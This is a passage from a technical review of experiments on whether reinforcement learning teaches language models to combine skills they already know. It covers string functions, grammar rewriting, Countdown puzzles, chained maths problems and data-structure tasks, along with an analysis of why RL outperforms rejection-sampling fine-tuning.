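Common training recipes do not include the block-by-block procedure, though some may produce a curriculum without it. For example, developers who already filter problems by difficulty can repeat the filtering as the model improves, adding harder problems once the model can sometimes solve them. This works only if the dataset contains problems of intermediate difficulty. If it has nothing between problems that the model solves half the time and problems that it solves once in a million attempts, and practice on the easier ones doesn't help with the harder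 ones, the model still needs about 125,000 visits to get its first reward.

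## Does RL teach a model to combine skills?

In several controlled experiments, RL taught models to combine operations they already knew, and the trained models also used combinations that the RL problems had not required. Most of the starting models that researchers checked already produced such combinations, but rarely or on the wrong problems. RL did not have this effect in every experiment. In *Select and Improve*, for example, RL helped the model improve the strategies it had learned from earlier fine-tuning and choose better among them, but added no new ones.

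### Chaining string functions

Yuan and colleagues wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing its vowels, reversing it or doubling each character. They gave each function a meaningless name, such as func_16, so that a model could not guess from the name what it did.

Training had two stages. In the first, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 50,000 problems that each used one function, with the function's code in the prompt. The researchers kept the correct answers, deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the resulting 116,000 examples. Without the code, the model had to remember what each function did.

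In the second stage, the model saw only the functions' names. The researchers divided the functions into two sets and ran RL on problems that combined two functions from the first set, such as func_2(func_16(x)). They then tested the model on combinations of functions from the second set. The reward depended only on the final string, and the run had no KL penalty.

After this training, the model solved 64 per cent of new two-function problems. Accuracy rose from about 5 to 30 per cent on problems with three functions and from 1 to 15 per cent on problems with four, although the RL problems never contained more than two. None of the tested pairs had appeared in the RL problems, so the model cannot have memorised them and must have learned something more general about nested functions.

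Two other runs started from the same fine-tuned model and did much worse. After RL on single functions, the model solved about 90 per cent of single-function problems, but fewer than 25 per cent of two-function problems and almost none with three or more. RFT on the two-function problems reached only 15 per cent accuracy on new two-function problems and never exceeded 2.6 per cent on three-function problems.

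After the run on single functions, the model probably failed to combine them because it usually did not attempt every function in a problem. If a model attempts every function, applies each correctly 90 per cent of the time, and makes independent errors, it should solve 81 per cent of two-function problems and 73 per cent of three-function problems. This model solved almost none of the three-function problems. Some functions lengthen the string, which makes the next step harder, but that can hardly account for such a large gap.

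### From skipped functions to slips

The models' answers support this explanation. One test problem applies three functions to "htoek": remove the vowels, double each letter, then alternate lower and upper case. The correct answer is "hHtTkK". The model from the first stage applied only the last function and answered "hToEk". After RL on single functions, the model removed the vowels and alternated the case but left out the doubling. The model trained on pairs of functions restarted several times and often repeated itself, but it applied all three functions and got the right answer.

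Yuan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort answers to three-function problems by type of error. Before RL, more than half of the answers left out the combination and more than 35 per cent got wrong how the functions fitted together, so at most 15 per cent could have followed the right plan. After RL on pairs of functions, no answer left out the combination and 28.1 per cent were correct. The most common error, at 55 per cent, was now a mistake inside a single function in an answer that showed a correct understanding of the structure.

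These figures suggest a higher attempt rate after RL. The 55 per cent could refer to all answers or only to the wrong ones, so the trained model followed the right plan in about 83 or 68 per cent of its answers, respectively, up from at most 15 per cent. It carried out all three steps correctly in 34 or 42 per cent of those cases, which corresponds to a step reliability of 0.70 or 0.75. Most of its remaining failures were errors in execution. It is harder to tell whether RL also changed step reliability, because the classification counts an error in a single function only when the model has followed the right plan, which it seldom did before RL.

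### Did the starting model lack the combination?

RL did not teach the model to combine two functions. With enough attempts, the fine-tuned model could already solve most two-function problems before RL, so RL had successes to reward. Some of these successes may have been accidental, though, because a model can skip a function that leaves the string unchanged and still give the right answer. One of the functions removes characters that aren't letters, and another shortens a string only if its length is odd, so both leave many strings unchanged.

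On longer problems, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew with the number of attempts. With five functions, the lead was about 4 percentage points on one attempt and 25 points on 1,024. Yuan and colleagues call this clear evidence of a new skill, because the gap grew on these problems but on easy ones it shrank, as Yue and colleagues had described.

A gap that widens with more attempts is not evidence that the starting model could never succeed, because its successes may just be too rare to show up. Suppose the starting model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts and the trained model once in 1,000. Their success rates differ by about 0.1 percentage points with one attempt and by 63 points with 1,024, but the difference almost disappears with a million. The result does show that many of these problems became solvable within about 1,000 attempts, which is a large practical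 change.

RL may have restored, at least in part, a general ability that the first training stage had suppressed. The original instruction-tuned Llama model had surely been trained on computer code with nested functions. The first stage may then have taught it to stop after applying one function, because all 116,000 examples did so. If RL restored the ability to continue, the model gained a skill compared with the start of the RL run, but less clearly compared with the original Llama.

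### A model with a known training history

Abdulsalam and colleagues raise a similar objection to the string experiment. When a model has been pretrained on much of the internet, it is hard to tell whether RL taught it a combination of skills or pretraining already supported that combination. They therefore pretrained a small network from scratch on data they generated, using the letter-rewriting task mentioned earlier.

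In one of the grammars, the letter "a" can expand to "qs", "q" to "nd" and "s" to "iq". Starting from "a", these rules give "qs", then "nds", then "ndiq". Every rule also works in reverse, so a model can reduce "ndiq" to "qiq", then "qs", then "a". The pretraining data consisted of long chains of such steps, each applying one rule in one direction.

For RL, the model received an expanded word and had to reduce it to a given letter within 256 tokens. It earned a reward if it used the right format and ended on the right letter, even if some intermediate steps were invalid. The researchers defined five difficulty levels by the length of a solution in single steps. At the easiest level, this solution fitted within the limit. At the next four, it was one, two, three or four steps too long, so the model could succeed only by finding a shorter route. The RL problems came from the first three levels.

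Before RL, the model was given 1,024 attempts at each problem. It solved 10 of 16 problems at the first level, three of 16 at the second, one of 16 at the third and none of the 32 at the top two levels. Because all 32,768 attempts at those 32 problems failed, its average success rate on them was probably below one in 10,000. After RL, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts.

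Because the researchers knew every rule, a program could check each step the model wrote. After about 5,000 training iterations, the model began to shift from single steps to merged ones, such as going from "qiq" straight to "a". By about iteration 12,500, merged steps outnumbered single ones. The model also learned to make two independent replacements at once, such as going from "ndiq" to "qs", though this came later. By the end of the run, most merged steps repeated ones from earlier checkpoints, so the model was reusing steps it had learned instead of relying on a new lucky guess each time.

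The pretraining data contained no merged steps, so this result gives stronger evidence than the string experiment did that RL produced something the model had not been taught. But which problems are out of reach depends on the token limit. With a longer limit, the starting model might have solved some of the hard problems one step at a time.

The result also depended on the pretraining data, in which the researchers varied how often one reduction followed another. When reductions rarely came in a row, RL produced few merged steps, even if the data contained as many reductions overall as a dataset that worked. The model needed to know each rule and to have practiced applying several reductions in a row, and RL then shortened those sequences.

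### Why RL beat imitation of successes

Both research teams compared RL with RFT, which also learns from the model's own correct answers. In the string experiment, RFT hardly improved after its first round. This comparison is inconclusive because the methods also differed in how often they sampled. RL sampled from the updated model at every step, while RFT built a large dataset and trained on it before sampling again.

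Abdulsalam and colleagues compared RFT and RL under more closely matched conditions, with the same problems, number of samples per problem, batch size and KL penalty. RFT improved faster at first, then levelled off, while RL kept improving and ended well ahead on the hardest problems. RFT also produced many shortcuts, but many of them broke the rules of the grammar. RL produced more valid shortcuts and fewer invalid ones.

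Their explanation starts from what each method does with an invalid step inside a successful answer. RFT imitates the whole answer, including the invalid step. GRPO also takes account of the failed answers to the same problem. Suppose n answers out of a group of G succeed, and some pattern appears in k₊ of the successes and k₋ of the failures. Each success scores √((G − n)/n) and each failure −√(n/(G − n)). Adding up the scores of all the answers that contain the pattern gives

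√(n(G − n)) × ( k₊/n − k₋/(G − n) ).

The sign depends only on the bracket, the pattern's share among successes minus its share among failures. In a group of eight with four successes, an invalid shortcut that appears in two successes and three failures gets a total of −1, so GRPO tends to make it less likely. A valid merged step that appears in three successes and one failure gets +2. RFT trains only on the four successes, so it teaches the model to imitate both patterns.

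This can't be the full explanation, because imitating successes also selects among patterns. In the example, the shortcut appears in five of the eight answers but only two of the four successes. A model that copied the successes exactly would use it 50 per cent of the time, down from 62.5 per cent. Abdulsalam and colleagues prove that with unlimited samples and very small updates, RFT and a simple form of RL move the model in the same direction. They attribute the later difference to repeated training on small sets of successes. Their groups had only four answers. RFT trains on everything in a successful answer, so if all four answers contain the same invalid step and one succeeds, RFT reinforces that step. In GRPO, the four answers' scores cancel out for that step.

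The same mechanism may partly explain why RFT failed on strings. When a model skips a function that happens to leave the string unchanged, its answer is still correct, so RFT trains the model to skip functions. Skipping is more common among wrong answers, so RL makes it rarer. More than half of the RFT model's answers to three-function problems still ignored the combination.

### Shortcuts in a pretrained language model

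In the letter grammar, each merged step is a fixed string, so the small network could have memorised the useful ones. In a revised version of the paper, earlier titled *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam and colleagues added a test of whether a model can learn a merged step as a general operation. They asked Qwen3-4B, a pretrained Alibaba model with 4 billion parameters, to simplify logic circuits.

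A circuit is a series of gates, each of which turns inputs of 0 or 1 into an output of 0 or 1. An exclusive-or gate, written ⊕, gives 1 when its two inputs differ, so B ⊕ B is always 0. A model can simplify A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) in two steps, to A ⊕ 0 and then to A. A merged step replaces the whole expression with A at once. The researchers represented the gates with unfamiliar symbols and taught their meanings through SFT on examples that removed one gate at a time. They then ran RL with a reward for the final answer only. The limit was 128 tokens.

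After SFT, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits for which single steps fitted within the limit. It rarely solved longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After RL, with 16 attempts each, it solved 27 of 40 circuits that required saving one line, 20 that required saving two, 6 that required saving three and 4 that required saving four. Every solution to these longer circuits contained a valid merged step, and none relied on an invalid one.

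The model had learned more than fixed strings. On all 42 test circuits where the two kinds of merged step required by RL were useful, the model applied them, even though the variable names changed from problem to problem. On seven of nine circuits, it also used a related simplification that neither SFT nor RL had required, X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X, where ∨ means "or". Like the other two, this simplification removes a part that always has the same value. The model never used a different kind of shortcut, (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X, where ∧ means "and", although it would have helped on 11 circuits. After RL, the model could extend an operation to a closely related one, but it had not learned to look for shortcuts in general.

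The model may already have been able to take these merged steps before RL, although after SFT it used none of the kinds that the examples had left out. Qwen3-4B had probably seen the laws of logic many times in pretraining, and unfamiliar symbols don't remove that knowledge once the model has learned what they mean. SFT on one gate at a time may also have discouraged shortcuts the model could otherwise have taken. The test shows that RL can make a model regularly use a combination it had used rarely or never, but not how much of that ability came from pretraining.

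### Countdown

Yuan and colleagues tested whether practice in combining string functions helps with a different task, Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target. For example, a player given 95, 14 and 18 can reach 99 with 95 + 18 − 14. They fine-tuned a model on the basic skills of both tasks, then ran RL only on the string task. Accuracy on three-number puzzles was about 17 per cent before RL, 20 per cent after RL on single functions and 35 per cent after RL that included pairs of functions. A model with the same string training but no fine-tuning on Countdown failed completely.

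Training on single functions produced only a small gain, so it is unlikely that RL helped just by giving the model more practice at answering. Something about combining functions carried over to arithmetic, perhaps a habit of continuing until the model has dealt with every part of the problem. But the model already solved 17 per cent of the puzzles, so it could already combine two arithmetic operations. On four-number puzzles, the trained model reached only about 6 per cent, while the other models scored close to zero.

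Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown itself. They point out that a problem with more functions in a row is mainly a longer problem, which a model may handle by repeating a familiar procedure. A stricter test keeps the length fixed and changes how the operations fit together, so they described each solution by its shape, ignoring the numbers. For example, 9/3 + 1 has the shape A/B + C. Three numbers allow 18 shapes and four allow 96, if different ways of writing the same calculation count as one.

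They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three and four numbers, with about the same number of puzzles for most shapes. In the length test, the trained models solved 68 to 75 per cent of five-number puzzles within 32 attempts, up from 2 to 8 per cent before RL. For the stricter test, they removed A/B + C and 14 related shapes from the 1.5-billion-parameter model's training set, and gave the model 1,024 attempts at each test puzzle both before and after RL. The table shows how often it used some of the missing shapes.

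| Shape left out of training | On its own puzzles, before RL | On its own puzzles, after RL | On all puzzles, before RL | On all puzzles, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A/B + C | 127 | 5,631 | 1,335 | 5,705 |
| A × B + C/D | 32 | 6,570 | 919 | 9,728 |
| A/(B + C) + D | 0 | 619 | 18 | 2,445 |
| A/(B/C + D) | 0 | 438 | 19 | 3,918 |
| (A − B)/C + D | 107 | 269 | 11,018 | 6,358 |
| All 15 shapes | 513 | 30,934 | 28,733 | 88,698 |

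The starting model already wrote all 15 of these shapes, but almost never on the puzzles where they worked. After RL, it used them about three times as often overall and 60 times as often on those puzzles. The model improved most at matching shapes to puzzles. A definition of ability based on which expressions a model can write would leave out nearly all of this gain.

Two other explanations could account for some of the result. First, a puzzle built for one shape may also have a solution of another shape, and the reward depends only on reaching the target. Unless the researchers removed such puzzles, the model may sometimes have been rewarded for a shape they meant to exclude. Second, the model could have learned a general search method, in which it tries expressions and checks each result until one reaches the target. This would be a useful skill that carries over to unseen shapes, even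 if the model didn't recognise in advance which shape a puzzle needs.

### Which combinations come first

The models learned some shapes faster than others. With four numbers, they first mastered balanced shapes, such as (A + B) × (C − D), which split the work into two equal parts. They then mastered left-heavy shapes, which have most of the work on the left, and finally right-heavy ones. When the final operation was division, the smallest trained model's answers were correct 88 per cent of the time for balanced shapes, 77 per cent for left-heavy shapes and 61 per cent for right-heavy shapes.

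One right-heavy solution is 8/(3 − 8/3) = 24. A model writing this from left to right must commit to dividing 8 before it has worked out the divisor. Park and colleagues tested this explanation by having a model write the operation first, as in div(x, y), which forced it to commit early for every shape. The difference between left-heavy and right-heavy shapes mostly disappeared, while balanced shapes remained the easiest.

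A model trained on correct expressions through SFT mastered the four-number shapes in the reverse order, starting with right-heavy ones, so the puzzles alone don't determine the order. The order under RL is consistent with RL's dependence on the model's own samples. SFT supplies correct examples of every shape from the start, while RL can reward a shape only after the model has used it successfully, so RL starts reinforcing easily produced shapes earlier. The reversal needs confirmation because the SFT comparison used one training run and its model was much less accurate.

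Park and colleagues also looked for the pattern in formal mathematics, using two-part proofs that a 32-billion-parameter model wrote after RL. Most of the work was in the second part in about 29 per cent of these proofs, compared with 35 per cent of the proofs in the model's earlier fine-tuning data. The model from just before RL was not available, so the change may have come from some other part of training.

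When the smallest model trained only on the easier three-number puzzles, all three runs failed. The same happened when the training set left out right-heavy subtraction and division. The model learned only to earn the small reward for correct formatting. With four-number puzzles alone, all three runs succeeded. A curriculum that begins with short problems can therefore fail if there is an easier way to earn reward, even when those problems use the right operations.

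### Chained mathematics problems

Strings, grammars and number puzzles make combinations easy to control, but they are far from ordinary reasoning. *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used mathematics problems instead, linking them so that each problem depends on the answer to the one before. Suppose the first problem asks for the sum of all n for which |2n − 7| = 3 (the answer is 7), and the second contains the number 1. The combined problem calls the first answer X, replaces the 1 with Y and adds the condition that Y is 6 less than X. The reward depends only on the final answer.

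This method was developed because GRPO provides no training signal when all the answers in a group are correct, and the number of training problems a model solves on every attempt grows as it improves. In one run on 12,000 problems, the share that the model always solved rose to about 75 per cent. Joining two easy problems creates a harder one that the model sometimes gets wrong.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on either the original problems or about 199,000 combined pairs, with the same number of updates. On average over six benchmarks, the models trained on pairs scored higher than those trained on the original problems, by 3.3, 3.7, 4.3 and 10.5 percentage points from the smallest model to the largest. The gain for the largest model probably overstates the benefit, because that model did badly when trained on the original problems, scoring 29.2 per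 cent compared with 37.5 per cent for the 14-billion-parameter model. The researchers also tested the models on chains of three problems, which neither kind of training had included.

| Model size | Chains of three solved after ordinary RL | Chains of three solved after RL on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

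This resembles the string experiment, in which practice on pairs also helped with longer chains. But models with ordinary RL already solved between 40 and 70 per cent of the chains, so they could already combine the skills. If a model's success on each of the three problems in a chain is independent of the others, the smallest model's gain corresponds to a rise in its success rate on each problem from 74 to 89 per cent. Solving each problem within a chain more reliably could explain the whole gain. The problem text also states how the parts connect, so the model has less to plan than in Countdown.

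Even so, making the second problem depend on the first one's answer seems to matter. With 12,000 training problems in each case, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 30.3 per cent over the six benchmarks after training on linked pairs and 28.1 per cent after single problems. When Xu and colleagues placed the same pairs side by side without linking them, the average fell to 24.8 per cent. When they linked the problems but gave the model the intermediate answer, it was 28.0 per cent. Pairs therefore improved on single problems only when the model had to find the first answer and then use it. Only 0.43 per cent of the answers they analysed reached the right final result with a wrong intermediate value, so a reward for the final answer also tested the first part.

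Lengthening the chains in stages worked better than starting with long ones. The 4-billion-parameter model trained on single problems until it stopped improving, then on pairs, then on chains of three. Its average rose from 28.1 to 34.4 and then to 36.4 per cent. Training on 12,000 chains of three without the earlier stages gave 29.8 per cent, slightly less than training on pairs.

In another test, the researchers started from a partly trained model and kept only the 7,200 problems that it solved on every attempt. Ordinary RL on these problems, with up to 32 attempts at each to find a failure, raised the average from 22.2 to 22.6 per cent. Training instead on pairs of the same problems, where the answer to one is used in the other, raised it to 24.9 per cent with eight attempts at each pair. The model could therefore still learn from combining problems that it already solved reliably.

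## Why do some experiments find that RL adds no new combinations?

Most experiments in which RL failed to produce new combinations trained the model on one skill at a time, so the model could earn the reward without combining them. One experiment did reward combinations, but RL improved the model only if earlier fine-tuning had included simple examples of them. Differences in whether the reward requires combining skills, and in how often the model already succeeds before RL, seem to explain most of the conflict with the positive results, while model size explains little of it.

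### Rewarding one skill at a time

For *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 programs that generate mathematics problems, each built around one method. To test whether RL teaches a model to combine skills, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 1,000 problems that each needed one of two skills, then tested it on problems that needed both. RL often worked well on the separate skills. On a task about rotating polygons, for example, accuracy rose by nearly 70 percentage points from 13 per cent. On most of the combined problems, accuracy rose by about 6 points or less. It rose by 7.5 and 15 points on the two best pairs, but much of that gain disappeared when the researchers swapped one skill in the pair for a similar one.

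Solving these combined problems takes more than carrying out one procedure after another. In one pair of training tasks, the model had to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and the real roots of a polynomial. In the matching test, it had to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factor into (x³ − 1)(x² + 1) and (x² − 4)(x² + 1), so the answer is x² + 1. Comparing the real roots would not find it, because the first polynomial has only the real root 1 and the second has 2 and −2. The model must extend the idea of a common factor from numbers to polynomials, which nothing in its training rewarded, and RL did not improve its performance on this pair.

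Some of the separate skills also stayed weak. Accuracy on a pattern-matching task rose only from 6 to 22 per cent, so the model would usually fail a problem that required this skill, even with a perfect plan.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* compares the two kinds of reward directly, using tasks on data structures such as lists and search trees. A single task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A compound task is a series of insertions and deletions, and the model has to give only the final state. The researchers used GRPO to train one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single tasks and another on compound tasks, for the same number of steps.

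Training on single tasks often improved those tasks but helped little with compound ones, especially when insertions and deletions alternated. Training on compound tasks substantially improved performance on compound tasks, and the model did about as well on single tasks as a model trained only on single tasks. The researchers found the same asymmetry with a Llama and an OLMo model, and in a small test on requests that needed one or several calls to software tools.

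Although the two runs had equal numbers of steps, the compound run practised far more operations, because each of its problems contained 5 to 10. The extra practice could explain part of its advantage, but not on the hardest task, where the model was already close to perfect at each separate operation. That task was to build a tree that repeatedly splits a list in half and then merges summaries of the halves. After training on single operations, the model's accuracy on whole trees still fell quickly to near zero as the lists grew. Compound training led to much higher accuracy, although it also dropped sharply on long lists.

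The paper's theory explains why a model can be accurate on single operations and still fail when it has to combine them. Suppose a model must insert the numbers 1 to 20 into a list, in order, and always makes a mistake when inserting the last one. It scores 95 per cent on a test that covers the 20 insertions separately, but zero on the whole series. High accuracy on whole series guarantees more about single operations. If a wrong first step always ruins the result, a model that completes 90 per cent of its series must get the first step right at least 90 per cent of the time. When a task branches, the model must also choose which operation to do next, which it never has to do when tested on single operations.

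Training on single operations can still be enough if the model already attempts the whole chain. It probably did in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, because the algebra problems spelled out every operation. Practice on single skills makes each step more reliable but does little to make a model attempt the whole chain more often if it rarely does so.

### Choosing among strategies the model already has

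The experiment with forward and backward strategies in *Select and Improve* is a stricter test, because earning the reward called for a strategy that some of the models lacked. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman used arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, where results wrap around after 10 and each problem renames the numbers. In an evaluation problem, the model gets a starting number and a list of steps and must find the result. In an inversion problem, it gets the steps and the result and must find the starting number. Forward reasoning applies the steps in order, which suits evaluation, while backward reasoning starts from the result and undoes the steps, which suits inversion.

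In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 worked solutions with two to five steps, then ran GRPO on problems with six to nine steps. The table shows accuracy on these longer problems.

| Strategy in the fine-tuning data | Problem type | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | Evaluation | 97.1% | 99.3% |
| Forward only | Inversion | 10.7% | 11.0% |
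| Backward only | Evaluation | 11.9% | 11.6% |
| Backward only | Inversion | 38.9% | 96.0% |
| Both | Evaluation | 64.3% | 97.1% |
| Both | Inversion | 27.1% | 94.1% |

There are only 11 possible answers, so a random guess is right 9 per cent of the time. A model with the wrong strategy for a problem did hardly better than that, before and after RL. It still received rewards, since eight random guesses include at least one correct answer about 53 per cent of the time. But rewarding a lucky guess reinforces whatever reasoning came before it, which here was the wrong strategy, so the model could learn very little about new methods from these rewards.

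The model that had learned both strategies took about 40 training steps to learn which one to use, then improved more slowly at carrying out each one. The slower improvement depended on training with hard problems. When the researchers instead ran RL on problems with two to five steps, the model still got much better at long evaluation problems, reaching 91.5 per cent, but reached only 32.2 per cent on long inversion problems.

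Sun and colleagues also tested whether models learn new strategies through RL. In one training task, the model had to count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's, which it can do by working through the cases. In the test, it had to count the words of length n that can be made from n − 1 copies of each of three letters. The quick method is to count all 3^n words and subtract the three that repeat one letter n times. On most tests of this kind, accuracy stayed near zero after RL. It rose by 10 points on one, but the model still used the old method on the easier cases. On a task about matrices, accuracy fell from 70 to 40 per cent.

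The *OMEGA* result is weaker evidence against new strategies than the arithmetic experiment, because the familiar method solved every training problem in *OMEGA* and finding another would not have increased the reward. In the letter-rewriting experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues, where RL did produce shortcuts, the token limit made the old method fail on many training problems. The forward-only model similarly needed a new method for inversion problems but did not find one. Krishnamurthy and colleagues leave open whether longer training on hard problems would have changed that.

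### A good method that disappears on harder problems

A model can also learn a good method through RL and then stop using it when the problems change. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to run string functions backwards. The prompt contains a function's code and one output, and the model must find several inputs that produce that output. One function replaces each digit with its difference from the next digit, ignoring the sign. For the last digit, the next digit is the first one. If a two-digit input gives 22, its digits must differ by 2, so 20, 31 and 42 are all correct. A model can work this out from the code, which Pang and Wang call derivation, or guess whole inputs and check them, which they call enumeration.

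After RL, the model scored about 91 per cent on new functions similar to the training ones and used derivation in 85 per cent of its answers. On functions whose outputs were longer or shorter than their inputs, it scored about 5 per cent and used derivation in only about half of its answers. In most failures, the model kept guessing until it reached the token limit.

Pang and Wang then mixed in an equal number of problems with reversible functions, such as reversing the string and adding 1 to every digit. Each of these problems has exactly one correct input, whereas 16 of the 100 possible two-digit inputs are correct in the example with the output 22. The reversible problems look less like the test, which asks for several answers, but guessing is much less likely to earn reward on them.

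Over three runs, the mixture raised the average score on the length-changing functions from 5.3 to 21.7 per cent, and the model used derivation 93 per cent of the time, up from 48. Adding more functions with several correct inputs did not help, so the improvement did not come from greater variety in the training set. The model also succeeded more often when it used derivation. If we treat the score as a success rate and assume that only derivation succeeds, derivation worked at most 11 per cent of the time before the mixture and 23 per cent after it, so it still failed most of the time. With a mixture of three reversible problems for each one that was not reversible, the model used derivation even more often but was less accurate, partly because it made more mistakes in carrying it out.

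Given these results, a low score on unfamiliar problems can mean either that RL taught no general method or that it taught one the model does not use on those problems. Sun and colleagues' accuracy figures alone don't show which explanation is right.

### Does the model need to see a combination first?

Another test in *Select and Improve* conflicts most directly with the string experiment by Yuan and colleagues. Krishnamurthy and colleagues chained arithmetic problems so that the answer to one part became a number in the next. They fine-tuned one model on data that included two-part problems with a single step in each part, and another on separate problems only. Both models then trained with RL on problems with three to five parts. The model that had seen two-part problems improved substantially, while the other did not improve at all. They conclude that RL can extend a model's ability to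 combine skills but does not teach it from scratch, and they note the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

The lack of any improvement on the chained problems suggests that the models rarely attempted the whole chain. Weak individual skills are an unlikely explanation. After fine-tuning, the models solved about 80 per cent of separate problems with two to five steps, and each part of a chained problem had only one or two steps. A model that attempted every part and got each right 80 per cent of the time would solve about half of the three-part problems before RL, which would give RL plenty of correct answers to reinforce.

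Yuan and colleagues started RL on pairs of functions, most of which their model could already solve given enough attempts. *Select and Improve* started RL on three-part problems, which its model almost never solved except by guessing. This may be why the two results differ. Running RL on two-part problems, starting from the model that had seen no combinations, would test this.

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) provides some support for this explanation. On chains of five string operations, direct RL never sampled a correct answer and so earned no reward, even with twice the generation budget. A short round of fine-tuning on examples of combinations, some of them imperfect, was enough for RL to start improving. On Python programs that combined three functions, RL improved without such examples. It reached 54.3 per cent accuracy with the full budget, while RL after the short fine-tuning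 reached 55.6 per cent with half of it. The examples were therefore essential for the string task but mainly reduced the number of samples needed for the Python task.

### Are the single skills good enough?

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (listed by ICLR in 2026 under its earlier title, *From Atomic to Composite*) argues that RL can combine skills only after the model has mastered each one. Cheng, Yin and colleagues invented biographies linked by 39 relations, such as "spouse" and "business partner". Qwen2.5-1.5B memorised some of the facts during fine-tuning and found others in the prompt. The researchers treat answering from each source as a separate atomic skill. A combined question requires both skills. For example, the prompt might name a magazine's new chief editor, and the model must remember who that editor's business partner is.

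The researchers tested three kinds of combined questions. Some followed a sequence of relations from the combined training questions, some put known relations in a new sequence, and some used a relation that was not in any training question.

| Training | Sequence in the training set | New sequence | New relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the two separate skills | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
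| The same skills, with part of the data used for RL | 28.4% | 28.3% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the separate skills, then RL on combined questions | 73.1% | 60.9% | 50.9% |
| Fine-tuning on combined questions | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |

RL on the separate skills barely improved accuracy on combined questions, while RL on 12,800 combined questions more than doubled it at every level. Among the questions that the model failed both before and after this second kind of training, 86 per cent of the errors before training involved facts in the prompt, and they came early in the reasoning. After training, 70 per cent involved remembered facts and came much later. This is consistent with the model having learned to link the two sources but sometimes failing to recall the last fact.

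The results of RL depended on how well the model had already learned the skills. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on only one of the two skills, the same RL did not produce good results across the three levels. They also started RL from several points during fine-tuning. RL worked poorly after 1,000 steps and much better after 2,000, although the model's accuracy on combined questions before RL had improved only moderately between those points. RL helped most when it started after around 3,000 steps.

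But the results do not show that a model must learn the skills separately before it can combine them. The closest test of new combinations used new sequences of known relations. On this test, models that started with fine-tuning on combined questions did just as well after RL as models that started with the separate skills, averaging 67.5 and 66.3 per cent over three runs. Starting with the separate skills had a clear advantage only on new relations, at 48.8 per cent against 31.5 per cent. With a small Llama model, starting with the separate skills was also better on new relations, but on new sequences it was worse, at 58.8 per cent against 71.5 per cent.

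A missing skill may not always prevent RL from working either. In one experiment in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), fine-tuning left out four atomic skills and RL used the full set. A model could regain missing skills by training on combinations that included them, but not by practicing them in isolation.

The experiment by Cheng and colleagues is also more like *Select and Improve* than the word "atomic" suggests. They count a question as testing one atomic skill even when answering it means following two to five relations in a row, such as finding the best friend of the mentor of someone's employee. The model had therefore had a lot of practice using one result to find the next before RL began. RL taught it to do this with facts from both memory and the prompt, which was a new combination, but the model already knew how to chain relations. Both experiments show that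 RL can build on chains the model has already learned.

### Which differences explain the conflict?

The table compares the main experiments by what the model had practised and what RL rewarded.

| Task and model size | Combinations in the earlier fine-tuning | What RL rewarded | Effect on combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| String functions, 8 billion | None | Pairs | 64% of new pairs solved |
| String functions, 8 billion | None | Single functions | Under 25% of new pairs solved |
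| Chained arithmetic, 1.5 billion | Two-part problems | Three to five parts | Large improvement |
| Chained arithmetic, 1.5 billion | None | Three to five parts | No improvement |
| Biographies, 1.5 billion | Chains within memory or prompt | Chains across both | 28% to 61% on new sequences |
| Biographies, 1.5 billion | Chains within memory or prompt | Chains within memory or prompt | No improvement on new sequences |
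| Data structures, 4 to 8 billion | No task-specific fine-tuning | Series of operations | Substantial improvement |
| Data structures, 4 to 8 billion | No task-specific fine-tuning | Single operations | Little improvement |
| OMEGA mathematics, 7 billion | No task-specific fine-tuning | Separate skills | Usually 6 points or less |

The evidence is strongest for the effect of rewarding combinations. Three research teams changed what RL rewarded while keeping the starting model the same or nearly so, and all three found that rewarding single skills did little to improve performance on combinations. This can't explain the failure in chained arithmetic, where RL did reward combinations. The outcome there depended on whether two-part examples were present, which a direct comparison also supports. Such examples may help by making the first successes common enough. That explanation fits the results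 of *Compositional Self-Improvement*, but nobody has tested it on the arithmetic task.

Pretraining may matter in the same way. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that RL produced few merged steps when reductions rarely followed one another in the pretraining data. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) also describes work by Gandhi and colleagues in which models that lacked certain reasoning habits gained less from the same training. Those models gained more after further pretraining on text rich in those habits. The idea that pretraining explains the conflict between the string and arithmetic experiments is still conjecture. The Llama and Qwen models in those experiments had almost certainly both seen a lot of nested computer code, and nobody has measured whether their pretraining differed enough to matter.

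Some types of combination are harder than others, as the tree-building results show. This doesn't explain why the string and arithmetic experiments had conflicting results, because both use chains in which one result feeds the next. It might explain why RL helped so little on Sun and colleagues' problems, since many of them require adapting a skill as well as applying it. But their training also never rewarded the model for combining skills, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Running RL on some of their combined problems and testing on others would help separate them.

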